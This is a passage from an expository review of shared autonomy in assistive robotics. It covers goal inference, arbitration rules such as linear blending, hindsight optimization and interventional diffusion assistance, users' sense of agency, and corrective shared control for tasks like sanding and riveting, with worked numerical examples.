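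*Probabilistic Human Intent Recognition for Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2019) formulates goal inference mathematically for assistive robots. Farhadi and colleagues report in their review that tests of this approach used both a joystick and a sip-and-puff device, which some people who cannot use a joystick can operate by sucking or blowing through a tube.

Robots can also use signals from the body, such as gaze and electrical activity in the muscles and brain. Farhadi and colleagues describe neural networks that learn to map these signals directly to intentions. The networks can be very accurate with enough training data, but they are hard to interpret and perform poorly on intentions that the training data don't include. Signals from muscles and the brain are also noisy, carry little information at a time, and vary between people and from one occasion to another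 in the same person. The review recommends combining several kinds of signal and continuing to adapt the system to its user.

### A goal missing from the list

The formula divides all the probability among the goals on the robot's list. Suppose the person is reaching for a bowl that isn't on the list. After 3 units of movement, 5 units remain to cup A and 7 to cup B, so the detours are 2 and 4. Cup A again gets 0.88, because the difference between the detours is still 2. The movement fits neither cup well, but the probabilities are the same as when the person was reaching for cup A.

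Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem on a simulated robot arm in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*. When the arm followed an ideal path to a goal that was not on the robot's list, the probability the robot assigned to one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1. Any rule that gave the robot more control as this probability rose would have steered the arm to the wrong place.

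Their solution is to estimate β separately for each goal, whereas earlier methods typically fixed it at 1. In its simplest form, the estimate is

β = tk / 2D,

where t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can act, and D is the detour. A large detour in a short time gives a low β, which means that the goal explains the movement badly. Multiplying by t allows for the fact that even someone heading for a listed goal makes more small errors as time passes. With the bowl, the detour for cup A is ten times as large as in the original example, so β for cup A is a tenth of what it was, even though the probability is unchanged. If β is below a threshold for every listed goal, the robot leaves control to the person and asks for demonstrations of the new task.

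Eleven people tested the method by steering the simulated arm with a keyboard. When the goal was on the list, the method did no worse than an earlier blending method and better than no assistance. When the task was new, either reaching a different place or pouring from a cup, participants made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with blending, which kept steering them towards the wrong goal. At this stage they did about as well as with no assistance, as expected, since the robot had left them in control.

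Participants then gave five demonstrations of each new task. After learning from these, the robot reduced the effort both tasks required, but it made the path more efficient only for pouring. The participants were mostly young men with a technical background, and Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator doesn't reproduce the difficulty of moving a real arm with a joystick.

Fu and colleagues try to prevent the problem by changing the list during the task. Their system gives a large language model a written description of the scene and asks it several times, in parallel, what the person might want to do next. Each answer names an action and an object, such as opening the oven. The system groups answers that mean the same thing and estimates how much of the range of likely goals it has covered:

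coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed exactly once) / (total number of proposals).

If two goals appear only once among 40 proposals, coverage is 0.95, the level at which the system stops collecting proposals. It drops the goals proposed only once and gives each remaining goal a prior probability proportional to how often the model proposed it. The joystick input then updates these probabilities. If the input doesn't fit any of the goals, the system returns control to the person and sends the language model the goals to reconsider.

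Twelve people tested this system on a real robot arm with household objects. It predicted their goals more accurately than CASPER, a 2025 system in which a model trained on images and text infers the task from recent joystick control and then carries it out automatically. Some participants complained that CASPER kept interrupting because it had predicted the wrong goal. Eleven of the twelve liked the new system best. It was no faster or more successful than plain joystick control, but people spent less of the time operating the joystick. The robot identified the objects by printed markers attached to them, so the results don't show how the system performs when it misidentifies something.

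The new system can still miss an unlisted goal. It returns control only when the person's input points more than 90 degrees away from the movement for every goal it is considering. Reaching for the bowl takes the hand about 56 degrees away from the line to cup A, so the system would not return control if the language model had failed to propose the bowl. With several goals spread around a table, almost any movement will be within 90 degrees of the movement for at least one of them. Asking the model for new goals during the task makes such omissions less likely, but the check is weaker than the one Zurek and colleagues use.

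### How people actually move

Path length is a crude guess at what people try to minimise. Dragan and Srinivasa saw some users move the robot's joints one at a time to simplify the task, and others take different routes to avoid obstacles. Someone who swings the whole arm sideways before extending it may seem to be heading for the wrong object until late in the movement.

When goals stand in a line, even a small deviation can make the formula favour the wrong one. Suppose cup A is 4 units straight ahead and cup B is 8 units straight ahead. The person wants cup A and moves the hand 3 units forward, but drifts 0.5 units to one side. The detour is now about 0.16 for cup A and 0.07 for cup B, because the hand has more distance left to correct the drift on the way to cup B. The formula therefore slightly favours cup B. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest giving nearer goals a higher prior in such cases.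 For the broader problem, they recommend learning the costs from recordings of people operating the robot, though this is harder for an arm with many joints than for a simple movement across a floor.

A designer could also lower β, so that the robot expects people to be less precise. The robot would then make fewer confident mistakes, but it would take longer to recognise the goal of someone who moves well. Zurek and colleagues instead estimate β from the movement, which avoids choosing one value for everyone. However, a very clumsy attempt to reach a listed goal can then look just like a good attempt to reach an unlisted one. They acknowledge this limitation, and it could matter a great deal for people with motor impairments, who are among the most likely users of assistive arms.

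### When the person's goal changes

Some methods assume that a person keeps the same goal throughout a task. If the robot already assigns that goal a probability near 1 when the person switches to another, it needs a lot of contrary evidence to detect the change.

Nguyen and colleagues include changes of mind in the model. In their main example, the player has an 80% chance of staying with the same ghost at each step and a 20% chance of switching. The program adjusts its probabilities to allow for a switch before it factors in the player's next move.

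Suppose there are two ghosts, and the program gives a probability of 0.95 that the player is chasing the first. The player then makes a move that is four times as likely for someone chasing the second. Without the adjustment, this move would raise the probability of the second ghost from 0.05 to only 0.17. The adjustment first raises it to 0.23, and the move then raises it to 0.54, which makes the second ghost the more likely target.

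The disadvantage is that the program can never be very sure which ghost the player is chasing. With two ghosts and a 20% chance of switching at each step, its belief in either one can't be above 0.8 at the start of a move, even if the player has chased the same ghost all game. The right chance of switching also depends on the length of a step. A 20% chance means a switch every five steps on average, which may be reasonable for moves in a game but is far too often for a joystick that the robot reads many times a second.

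Fu and colleagues use a simpler safeguard, capping the probability of each goal at 0.95. Their language model also proposes new goals as the situation changes. For example, once the person has opened the oven, putting food in it becomes a likely next goal.

### When the input isn't what the person meant

All these methods treat the person's input as evidence of a goal, but the input may not be what the person intended. A user may blow into a sip-and-puff device too hard, or forget which command does what. In *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2021) therefore separate the physical action the user intended from the one the device measured.

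A sip-and-puff device can recognise four actions: a hard or soft sip and a hard or soft puff. A robot can move in more directions than four commands can control, so the user moves it in one direction at a time and uses some of the commands to switch between directions. A puff of the wrong strength can therefore switch the controls to another direction instead of moving the robot.

Suppose a soft puff moves the robot and a hard puff switches the controls. From the task so far, the system gives a probability of 0.9 that the user wants to move and 0.1 that the user wants to switch. The device then measures a hard puff. If this user's soft puffs register as hard 20% of the time, and hard puffs register correctly 90% of the time, the two explanations have weights of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The user probably meant to move, even though the device measured the command to switch. (These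 figures are for illustration; the system learns the real ones from each user in training sessions.)

In a pilot study, Gopinath and colleagues limited a joystick and a head-operated device to the same commands as the sip-and-puff device. People performed worse with the restricted controls, and the results became similar across all three devices. This suggests that how a device maps actions to commands can affect the signal as much as how a person physically operates it.

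Ten people then used the sip-and-puff device to steer a simulated robot. The system either blocked commands it classified as unintended or replaced them with the most likely intended ones. This help significantly reduced completion time, the number of switches, mental workload and frustration. But the method needs some information about the user's goal to interpret a command. Without it, the system has to infer the goal and the intended command together, and a mistake about one can cause a mistake about the other.

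The robot's assistance can also affect the person's input. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, people moved less precisely when the robot took over much of the movement, which made their goals harder to predict. Some followed the robot's motion without realising that they were no longer in control. But when the robot headed for the wrong object, people quickly moved against it, which was evidence that the prediction was wrong.

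## Assistance to the human: combining the two inputs

Once a robot has estimated what a person wants, it still has to combine its own movement with the person's. The most common arbitration rule is *linear blending*, the weighted average of the two inputs described earlier:

u = (1 − a)h + ar.

Here h is the person's input, r is the machine's action, u is the action the robot carries out, and a is the machine's weight, from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the machine does). If the person steers left at 10 centimetres per second with the joystick, the machine would move forward at the same speed, and a is 0.3, the robot's hand moves left at 7 centimetres per second and forward at 3.

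Dragan and Srinivasa showed that many older kinds of assistance fit this formula. They trace assistance back to 1963, when Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even if the operator moved imprecisely. Some later systems gave obstacles an imaginary repelling force, which amounts to a blend with a fixed weight. Others used "virtual fixtures", which hold the hand to a planned path as a ruler guides a pencil. Here r is the person's own movement projected onto the path, and a determines how stiff the guide is. If a robot takes over completely once the hand is close to an object, a jumps from 0 to 1. *BlenDAgger* (2026) uses the formula to correct a robot's learned policy rather than to help a person reach a predicted goal.

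### Timid and aggressive assistance

Since so many systems fit the formula, the interesting differences are in how a changes during a task. Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that it should depend on how confident the robot is in its prediction. One of their measures of confidence is

c = max(0, 1 − d/D),

where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is a cut-off distance. If D is 40 centimetres, confidence is 0 at 40 centimetres from the cup, 0.5 at 20 and 0.9 at 4. The robot could instead use the probability it assigns to the goal, such as the 0.88 for cup A in the earlier example.

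A designer still has to choose how the machine's weight a responds to its confidence c. *Timid* assistance gives the machine a small weight even when its confidence is high, while *aggressive* assistance gives it a large weight even when its confidence is low.

Any blend can stall if the two inputs cancel out. If the machine moves in exactly the opposite direction to the person, at k times the person's speed, the hand stops when a = 1/(k + 1), which is 0.5 for equal speeds. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the person can get out of such a stall by moving differently, except in perverse cases, such as a machine that opposes every possible input with exactly the weight that cancels it. The proof doesn't guarantee that the hand can then move where the person wants.

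They studied how aggressive assistance should be in the experiment already described, in which eight students grasped the farther of two objects. Each student did four types of task, each with both timid and aggressive assistance. The target was either easy to reach or at the limit of what the interface allowed, and the robot's prediction was either right or wrong. To make the prediction right, the researchers told the robot which object was the target. In the tasks with wrong predictions, the robot predicted the nearest object, so it headed for the wrong one until the student's input got closer to the target.

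The timid mode gave the machine more weight as its confidence rose, but never full control. The aggressive mode gave it full control as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds compared with right ones, and aggressive assistance added 19.4 seconds compared with timid assistance.

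This last figure makes aggressive assistance look worse than it was, because the robot was wrong in half the tasks by design. When the prediction was wrong, the timid mode was significantly faster. When it was right, the two modes were about equal on easy tasks, and every student was faster with the aggressive mode on hard tasks. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive assistance would be faster overall if the robot were wrong less than 16% of the time. The study had only eight students and one kind of error, so the exact threshold is unlikely to hold for other robots, but it shows how much a wrong prediction can slow people down.

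Students mostly preferred whichever mode was faster for a task. But on easy tasks, when the prediction was right, some chose the slightly slower timid mode because they felt more in control. Others had much stronger preferences than the difference in time would explain. Students also said they welcomed help when they could see that the robot had identified the task correctly.

The results also helped to explain a disagreement in earlier work. You and Hauser had found that users preferred a fully autonomous mode on a hard task where autonomy saved a lot of time. Kim and colleagues, whose participants had spinal cord injuries, had found a preference for manual control on grasping tasks, where the two modes took about the same time. In their 2013 paper, Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that the right arbitration depends on the robot's confidence in itself, its confidence in the user, and "even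 the particulars of the user".

### When the average is worse than either input

Blending can be unsafe even when the machine correctly predicts the person's goal. For example, a person might be driving a powered wheelchair towards a door with a post in the way. The person steers to pass the post on the left, and the machine plans to pass it on the right. Both routes are safe and lead to the door, but their average goes straight into the post.

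Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, used this kind of case to argue that averaging itself is the problem. Adjusting the weight doesn't help much. Suppose the middle of the wheelchair must stay at least 0.4 metres from the middle of the post. The person would pass 0.5 metres to the left and the machine 0.5 metres to the right. If the machine's weight is a, the blend passes a − 0.5 metres to the right, which is safe only if a is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. The person gets almost no help at the low weight, and at the high one the machine overrides a choice that was already safe.

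Trautman's alternative is to consider many possible paths for the person, the robot and any moving obstacles, such as people in a crowd, and give each combination of paths a joint probability. This probability depends on how well each path fits the observations so far, how safely and efficiently the robot's path gets through the obstacles, and how closely the robot's path agrees with the person's. The robot then follows the path it has in the most probable combination.

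In the version he works through, the agreement between a robot path and a person's path a distance x apart is

exp(−x²/2γ),

where a smaller γ ties the robot more closely to the person. At the post, the person's path and the machine's right-hand path are 1 metre apart. If γ is 0.1 and the person's intended path is treated as certain, agreement is e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, for the right-hand path and 1 for the left-hand path. Even if the machine rates the right-hand path twice as highly on safety and efficiency, the left-hand path comes out about 74 times as probable. The machine gives up its favourite route and helps the person pass safely on the left.

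Trautman also proves, under several assumptions, that linear blending is suboptimal. "Optimal" means the most probable combination under his joint model, so the result matters only to someone who accepts that standard. The proof represents the predictions for the person and the robot as sums of bell curves, each curve standing for one likely path. It assumes that blending picks the single best path for each party separately and averages the two. At least one of the predictions must also have more than one peak, as the machine's does at the post, with one peak on each side.

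If both predictions have a single peak and agreement takes the form above, blending is optimal. According to the theorem, blending is suboptimal whenever there is more than one peak, but the proof shows only that the best answer isn't always the average. Trautman notes that blending is still optimal if the person's best path and the machine's lie close together. He expects this to be the exception when there are several peaks, since the person would have to choose the route that the machine also ranks highest.

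He also objects that blending with a predicted goal counts the person's input as evidence twice. The input first helps to determine the goal, which shapes the machine's action, and then it enters the average again as h. He argues that averaging is unnecessary if the machine's plan already takes full account of what the person is doing.

Dragan and Srinivasa's version can avoid the post if the machine predicts the person's route as well as the destination, because r would then also go left. It can also set a to 0 or 1 near obstacles. But the designer has to add these precautions, whereas Trautman's method gets the same result from its model of the situation. Trautman ran no experiments and said it was still unclear whether the approach was viable. His method also needs a good model of the person's likely paths, which may be hard to obtain. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) reports that the approach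 has since been used for wheelchair navigation, among other tasks.

It is now widely known that a blended action can be worse than either party's own. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) notes this problem and sorts the alternatives to explicit blending into two groups. In control switching, one party has all the control at any moment. In "indirect blending", the shared action is the solution to an optimisation problem, for example one that changes the person's command only as much as needed to avoid a collision.

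### Helping before the goal is clear

If the value of a depends on confidence in a single goal, the robot gives little help while two goals remain about equally likely. When a person crosses a room towards a cluttered table, that could last for most of the movement. Javdani and colleagues instead choose the robot's action by its expected cost over every possible goal.

Finding the best action in their POMDP would mean planning for everything the robot might later learn about the goal. Their approximation, *hindsight optimization*, skips this by assuming that the true goal will become known right after the next action. The calculation has three steps:

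1. For each goal, work out the cost of taking an action now and then doing as well as possible for that goal.
2. Multiply each cost by the probability of its goal and add up the results.
3. Take the action with the lowest total.

The robot picks the action m that minimises Σ P(G)C_G(m), where P(G) is the probability of goal G and C_G(m) is the cost from the first step.

Suppose the cost is the distance left to the cup the person wants. One cup is 4 units ahead of the hand and 3 to the left, and the other is 4 ahead and 3 to the right, so both are 5 units away. The robot can move 1 unit straight ahead or 1 unit directly towards the left cup. Moving ahead leaves 4.24 units to either cup. Moving towards the left cup leaves 4 units to that one and 4.82 to the other. If the cups are equally likely, the averages are 4.24 and 4.41, so the robot moves ahead. If the probability of the left cup is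 0.88, moving towards it leaves an average of 4.10 units and is the better choice. The robot helps in both cases, without waiting until it is sure which cup the person wants.

The approximation assumes that the goal is about to become clear anyway, so the robot never moves just to find out what the person wants. This known weakness matters less with a joystick than in many other problems, because the person keeps giving evidence without being asked.

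Javdani and colleagues compared their method, hindsight optimization, with predicting a goal and then blending the two inputs, in a study where people grasped objects with a robot arm. People finished faster and used less joystick input with hindsight optimization, but they were divided about which method they preferred. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had found that people were more satisfied when they finished sooner, even if they lost some control. One participant complained that the robot "did things that I was not expecting and resulted in unplanned motion". Another disliked the method at first but later came to prefer it slightly.

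One person who preferred it changed strategy altogether. Although the robot was supposed to assist, this person let it do most of the work and pushed the joystick only to correct it towards the right object. In all three trials, the person gave no input in one direction, because all the objects lay that way and the robot was already moving towards them.

### Learned assistance

Hindsight optimization needs a cost function for each goal and a way to calculate the robot's next action. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) instead used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error how good each action is in each situation. The machine then takes the action closest to the person's among those the network rates as good enough.

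Suppose a person flying a simulated rocket asks for a thrust of 2, and every thrust from 5 to 9 scores within 20% of the best one. The machine uses 5, since this is the smallest change that makes the action acceptable. If the person had asked for 6, the machine would have left the input unchanged. The 20% tolerance has much the same role as the parameter a in a blend. A wide tolerance lets almost any input through, and a tolerance of zero allows only the highest-scoring action. But the machine doesn't average the two inputs, so with a good scoring function it wouldn't steer into the post.

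Yoneda and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use, to move the person's input towards expert behaviour. As *Shared Autonomy with IDA* describes the method, they trained the network to remove random noise added to an expert's actions. When a person is in control, the system partly covers the person's action with noise, and the network then removes the noise. Because the network has seen only expert actions, the result resembles something an expert might do. It also stays close to what the person asked for, because the noise leaves part of the original action intact.

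The amount of noise, from 0 to 1, determines whether the person or the machine has more influence. At 0 the person's action passes through unchanged, and at 1 almost nothing of it survives. Yoneda and colleagues got the best control at 0.2. The demonstrations contained no information about the goal, so the person can pursue goals of their own, but the machine can learn about the goal only from the person's input.

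Others tried to give people more freedom by changing what the machine learns to maximise. Du and colleagues (2021) trained an assistant to increase the number of future states the person could reach, without inferring a goal. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* notes that this usually performs worse than inferring the goal, because the assistant doesn't directly help the person reach it. Tan and colleagues (2022) limited the number of interventions by penalising the machine for each one during training. Their method needs a model of the particular person for training, and the penalty applies even to useful interventions.

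More recent systems can use a general robot policy in place of one trained for a single game or task, but even with these much better models they still need a sensible arbitration rule. *SAPS* (2026) combines teleoperation with a pretrained vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In simulation, 14 people succeeded in 44.0% of trials both without help and with a fixed half-and-half blend, although successful trials were quicker with the blend. The blend also didn't reduce their workload, probably because one task required a long movement in the opposite direction to the model's. With a weight of 0.5, two equal and opposite inputs cancel out, as in the stall that Dragan and Srinivasa described. Letting people take over completely raised the success rate to 65.5%.

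### Intervening only when every goal would benefit

The diffusion copilot changes the person's action at every step, whether or not it needs changing. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (interventional diffusion assistance) keeps the same kind of copilot but adds a rule for when to use it. At each step, either the person's action or the copilot's goes through unaltered.

The rule begins with an expert policy trained in simulation, which *can* see the goal. This policy provides a value, Q, for any action: the total reward to expect if the expert took over after it. For every possible goal, the system checks whether the copilot's action has a higher value than the person's. It then calculates

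A = (share of goals for which the copilot's action is better) − (share for which it is worse),

and uses the copilot's action only if A = 1.

Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a rocket with three thrusters has to land between two flags, illustrates the rule. The flags can be in any of nine places. If the rocket is about to flip over, levelling it is better for all nine, so the copilot steps in. If the person is drifting to the left, the copilot's action might be better for four places and worse for five. A is then −1/9, so the person keeps control. In the wheelchair example, the same rule would stop the person from steering into the post but let them choose which side to pass it on.

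*Shared Autonomy with IDA* also proves two guarantees. If the person is close to optimal, the combination does at least as well in expected reward as the person alone. If the person is close to the worst possible, the combination does at least as well as the copilot. Most people fall somewhere in between, where neither guarantee applies. The guarantees also assume that the system has the true list of goals. In a simulated arm task, an ideal pilot hit 18.8 targets a minute. With IDA, the rate was also 18.8 when the system had the real range of goals, but it dropped to 18.0 when the system had to guess them.

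In the same arm task, the constant diffusion copilot hit no targets, even with the ideal pilot. The researchers suggest that the copilot couldn't work out the precise target from the pilot's actions. They had kept the noise setting of 0.2 from Yoneda and colleagues' experiments, so a different setting might have reduced performance less.

Eight people then played Lunar Lander with a two-joystick game controller. Each did 90 landings without help, 90 with the diffusion copilot and 90 with IDA, in blocks of 30, without being told which was which. The table shows how the landings ended.

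| Control | Landed on target | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Diffusion copilot | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

IDA had by far the best success rate, but more than twice as many crashes as the constant copilot. That may be a good trade-off in a game, but the operator of a real aircraft might prefer the copilot, because crashing is much worse than hovering too long.

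People rated IDA as easier to use than the constant copilot and felt more in control with it. They also thought their inputs had more effect on the rocket, about as much as when they flew alone. This is one of the few cases where both performance and people's feeling of control improved compared with earlier assistance. But the participants were very bad at the task alone, and the system needed a simulation to train its expert. People might feel differently about a machine that sometimes replaced their action completely if they could already do the task fairly well.

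The comparison with Tan and colleagues' method used only simulated pilots. A pilot whose actions were randomly corrupted succeeded 21% of the time alone, 58% with a copilot when interventions were penalised, and 83% with the same type of copilot under IDA's rule. The copilot therefore still helped a lot under both kinds of restraint.

### Performance and the sense of agency

A person can perform a task better with a robot's help and still feel that the robot did it. Psychologists call the feeling of control over events the *sense of agency*. On one influential account, people compare what they expected an action to do with what happened, and their sense of agency weakens when the two noticeably differ. Arbitration often creates such differences by design, by making the robot do something other than what the person commanded with the joystick.

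Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested this with 24 people who used a joystick to move a robot arm to objects and grasp them. In one part of the study, the arm blended the two inputs with a weight of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and participants didn't know which. In another, they could set the weight at any time with a dial. The blend changed only the direction of movement. The joystick set the speed, so the arm stopped when the person let go, even at full assistance.

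With more assistance, task performance improved but people reported less sense of agency. They seem to have felt less in control simply because the arm was going in a direction they hadn't chosen, even though it was a better one. Wrong predictions can't explain the loss, because the arm had been given the correct goal in advance. The arm also couldn't have caused it by moving on its own, because it moved only when people used the joystick.

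The improvement in performance is less informative. Collier and colleagues measured performance by the length of the hand's path, and the robot's own policy was to move straight to the goal. Giving that policy more weight was almost bound to shorten the path. A task where the best movement is less obvious would be a harder test.

They also suggest that a robot could monitor part of the sense of agency as it works by measuring the angle between the person's command and the movement it carries out. If the person pushes left and the machine would go forward at the same speed, giving each half the weight moves the hand at 45 degrees to the command. If the machine's direction is only 20 degrees from the person's, the angle is 10 degrees. A robot could reduce a when this angle grew too large. But the angle can't show whether a particular person minds, so a welcome correction would count the same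 as an unwelcome one.

Collier and colleagues review other studies with similar results. In the study of people with spinal cord injuries, participants used a robot arm for three weeks. The autonomous mode took significantly less effort, but by the end the average satisfaction score was higher for manual control. In another study, participants could adjust the arbitration themselves, and they chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it. In a robot feeding task, people tended to prefer the modes that took more effort but left them more control.

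More automation can sometimes increase the sense of agency, as it did in several studies that Collier and colleagues cite, mostly from outside robotics. The ratings for IDA are consistent with this, although they come from different questions about a different task. One possible reason is that IDA leaves many of a person's actions unchanged, while a blend alters nearly all of them a little. No study here compares IDA and blending with the same people and the same robot.

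Assistance can also change what people try to do. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019) tested a system that changes a person's commands only as much as safety requires, using a simulated race car and a robot that has to balance. People were cautious without assistance, but with it some deliberately drove at the edge of what was safe, or tried to make the system fail, to find out how reliable it was. The researchers hadn't explained how the assistance worked, and they thought people were exploring it as they learned. A trial that counts only accidents could therefore underestimate how much the assistance protects people, because they took more risks when they had it. It could also miss a danger if people keep taking those risks when the assistance is off.

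### Arbitration rules that drift

All the adaptive rules so far set the machine's authority using information gathered during the task, such as the distance to a goal or the person's latest input. But the machine's actions affect the task, so they also affect this information and, through it, the machine's own authority.

In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) show how this can go wrong in an aircraft where the automation's authority depends on the pilot's workload. They define workload as the square of the pilot's control input plus the square of its rate of change. A safety filter lets the automation help as long as the workload stays between two limits, which adapt during the flight.

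In a simplified case, the upper limit is 20% above the pilot's recent workload, which is 10, and a faulty sensor makes the automation push the nose down. The pilot pulls back, and workload rises to 12. This is within the limit, so the filter allows the faulty assistance to continue. Soon 12 is the recent workload and the limit is 14.4. The pilot pulls harder, and the limit rises again. The filter never detects a violation because its limit rises with the pilot's workload.

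In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, people regained control by moving against the robot, since this lowered its confidence. Resistance may not have that effect here. If a rule treats a high workload as a sign that the pilot needs more help, resistance could even increase the assistance that the pilot is fighting. A confidence rule based on distance could have a similar flaw if it measured from the robot's hand, because the machine would raise its own confidence in the wrong cup by carrying the hand towards it.

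Uzun and Yildiz's solution is to calculate the limits from a flight that isn't happening. When the assistance starts, the system also starts a simulation of the same aircraft and pilot with no assistance. The workload limits follow the simulated pilot, so a fault in the real automation can't move them. A further condition keeps the real aircraft close to the simulated one:

eᵀWe ≤ η².

Here e is the difference between the two states, the matrix W weights each part of that difference, and η is the largest deviation the designer allows. At each moment, the filter changes the automation's proposed assistance as little as possible to satisfy all the conditions. Switching the assistance off always satisfies them, so the filter always has a permissible option.

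The tests simulated an F-16 whose pilot had to follow a changing pitch angle, with four kinds of severe faulty assistance. The method stopped the limits from drifting. An equation with a gain, a lead time and a lag took the place of a human pilot, and the same kind of equation produced the unassisted flight for comparison. A real pilot who was tired, or who flew differently when assisted, might not match such an equation.

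The method also needs as input the pitch angle the pilot is trying to follow. A robot arm that is still working out which cup the person wants has no such target, so it would need a separate unassisted simulation for each possible goal. The limit on deviation also restricts good assistance as well as bad. If η is small, the machine can't take the aircraft far from where the pilot would have taken it alone, which is a problem when the pilot is about to make a serious mistake.

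## Assistance to the machine: corrections and takeovers during a task

When a robot can already do most of a job, a person can help by changing only the part it gets wrong. The sanding robot from the earlier example works this way. Hagenow and colleagues call the method *corrective shared autonomy* and describe it with a sum:

x = xₙ + δy.

Here xₙ is the robot's planned command at a given moment, δy is the person's correction and x is the resulting command. Each is a list of numbers, such as a force, a position and a speed. The person can change only some of these numbers, depending on the task.

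In the earlier example, the person added 3 newtons to a planned 10. Suppose the plan also keeps the sander 50 millimetres from the edge of the board and tilts the disc by 5 degrees, and the designer lets the person correct the force and the position but not the tilt. If the person sees a rough patch a little further in and also adds 5 millimetres to the distance, the sander presses with 13 newtons, 55 millimetres from the edge, and keeps its 5-degree tilt.

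In corrective shared autonomy, the robot carries on with its plan when the person gives no input. Blending the two commands in a weighted average would slow the robot down, because an idle joystick still counts as an input of zero.

The correction also builds up and fades smoothly, following the equation

δy″ + bδy′ + kδy = u,

where u is the person's input and b and k set the damping and stiffness, as for a weight on a spring. If the person holds the control steady, the correction settles at u/k, which lets the designer limit its size. If the person lets go, it returns to zero. The equation also filters out some of the jitter from an unsteady hand.

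Some corrections prevent a fault, as when a person sees that a bolt is out of line with its hole and moves it in time. Others repair a fault that has already happened, such as a missed spot of paint, so the robot has to go back. In Hagenow and colleagues' system, the person slows the robot by pushing against its direction of travel. The speed is multiplied by 1 − γp, where p is the strength of the push, from 0 to 1, and γ is a setting. If γ is 2, a half-strength push stops the robot and a full push sends it backwards at its normal speed.

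Six people aged 20 to 27 tried the system on three jobs modelled on aircraft manufacturing: inserting three rivets, polishing an engine cowling and rolling vinyl onto a curved surface. The researchers built faults into the robot's plans. Two rivets were 3 millimetres out of line, the polishing was too light to remove a patch of black marker, and one of the ten rolling passes would crease the vinyl. Participants also did each job by hand and with "divisible" shared control, in which they steered the tool's position while the robot handled its orientation. The table shows the average number of seconds participants spent providing input, out of the average total.

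| Task | By hand | Divisible control | Corrective control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivets | 7.9 of 8.5 | 34.9 of 64.0 | 9.8 of 44.3 |
| Polishing | 7.7 of 7.7 | 21.5 of 24.1 | 6.3 of 12.3 |
| Vinyl | 45.9 of 47.2 | 46.5 of 82.7 | 14.7 of 118.6 |

Corrective control needed much less input than divisible control on every task, with similar quality for the polishing and the vinyl. Hagenow and colleagues write that total time tended to be lower than with divisible control for all three tasks, but in their figures it was higher for the vinyl. They had slowed the robot to give people time to spot problems. Working by hand was fastest on every task, so the advantage of corrective control over manual work, at least on the vinyl, was that it took less effort.

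With six participants, the researchers reported only descriptive statistics. The faults were in fixed places and everyone practised each task first, so participants may have known where to expect them. In a factory, finding a fault could be harder than correcting it.

### Choosing what the person can correct

In that study, the researchers chose the correctable variables by hand. In a follow-up, Hagenow and colleagues derived them from expert demonstrations. They assumed that the robot would probably need correcting where experts vary their actions from one piece to the next.

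Suppose an expert sands five boards. At the same point on each, the expert presses with 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 newtons respectively, while moving at 60, 55, 50, 45 and 40 millimetres a second. The robot's plan uses the averages, 10 newtons and 50 millimetres a second. The expert moves 5 millimetres a second slower for every extra newton, so one knob can control both force and speed. The distance from the edge is the same on all five boards, so the knob doesn't change it.

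The method finds such combinations for each moment of the task by principal component analysis, which looks for the direction in which the data vary most, then the next direction at right angles to it, and so on. The knob's normal range is three standard deviations either side of the average. In the example, three standard deviations are about 4.2 newtons and 21 millimetres a second, so a full turn makes the sander press with 14.2 newtons and move at 29 millimetres a second.

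A board could be tougher than any in the demonstrations, so the system includes an override. At the end of the normal range, the person feels the control stiffen sharply. The correction then grows for as long as the person keeps pushing against the resistance. The override allows larger corrections, but only of the kinds the demonstrations contained. For example, a knob for force and speed can't steer the sander around a clamp left on the board.

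Nine people tested the method by cleaning marker and paint off a scale model of an aircraft fuselage. In one task, they used a knob that raised the force and tool speed and slowed the movement across the surface. This combination accounted for 86% of the variation in six demonstrations. The other task also required passing close to a raised stiffener, so participants used a device that moved in three directions. They removed 90% of the colour with the knob, compared with 77% for the robot alone, and 96% with the three-direction device, compared with 57% for the robot alone. Average usability scores were above 88 out of 100 in both tasks.

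The comparison with the robot alone favors the method because every participant sent the tool back for at least one more pass, so part of the improvement may come from extra cleaning time. The researchers also gave the demonstrations themselves and didn't test another way of controlling the robot, so it is unclear how much the choice of variables contributed.

### Reshaping the path ahead

A person can also correct a robot's planned path. *Perception-Aware Human-Assisted Navigation of Mobile Robots on Persistent Trajectories* (Cognetti et al., 2020) presents a method for doing this with mobile robots. Hagenow and colleagues describe it as letting people apply standard transformations, such as shifting, scaling and rotating, to a B-spline path.

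A B-spline is a smooth curve whose shape depends on a few control points. Each point on the curve is a weighted average of the control points,

r(s) = Σ Nᵢ(s)pᵢ,

where s is the position along the curve, pᵢ are the control points and the weights Nᵢ(s) add up to 1. Shifting every control point 2 metres to the left therefore shifts the whole path 2 metres to the left.

Suppose a robot is circling a building to inspect it, and a van parks in its way. The person could enlarge the loop by half, so that a point 4 metres from the centre moves to 6 metres. The robot would still do all the steering, but it would be further from the other walls too. Moving a single control point would bend only the nearby part of the path, but the person would have more points to manage.

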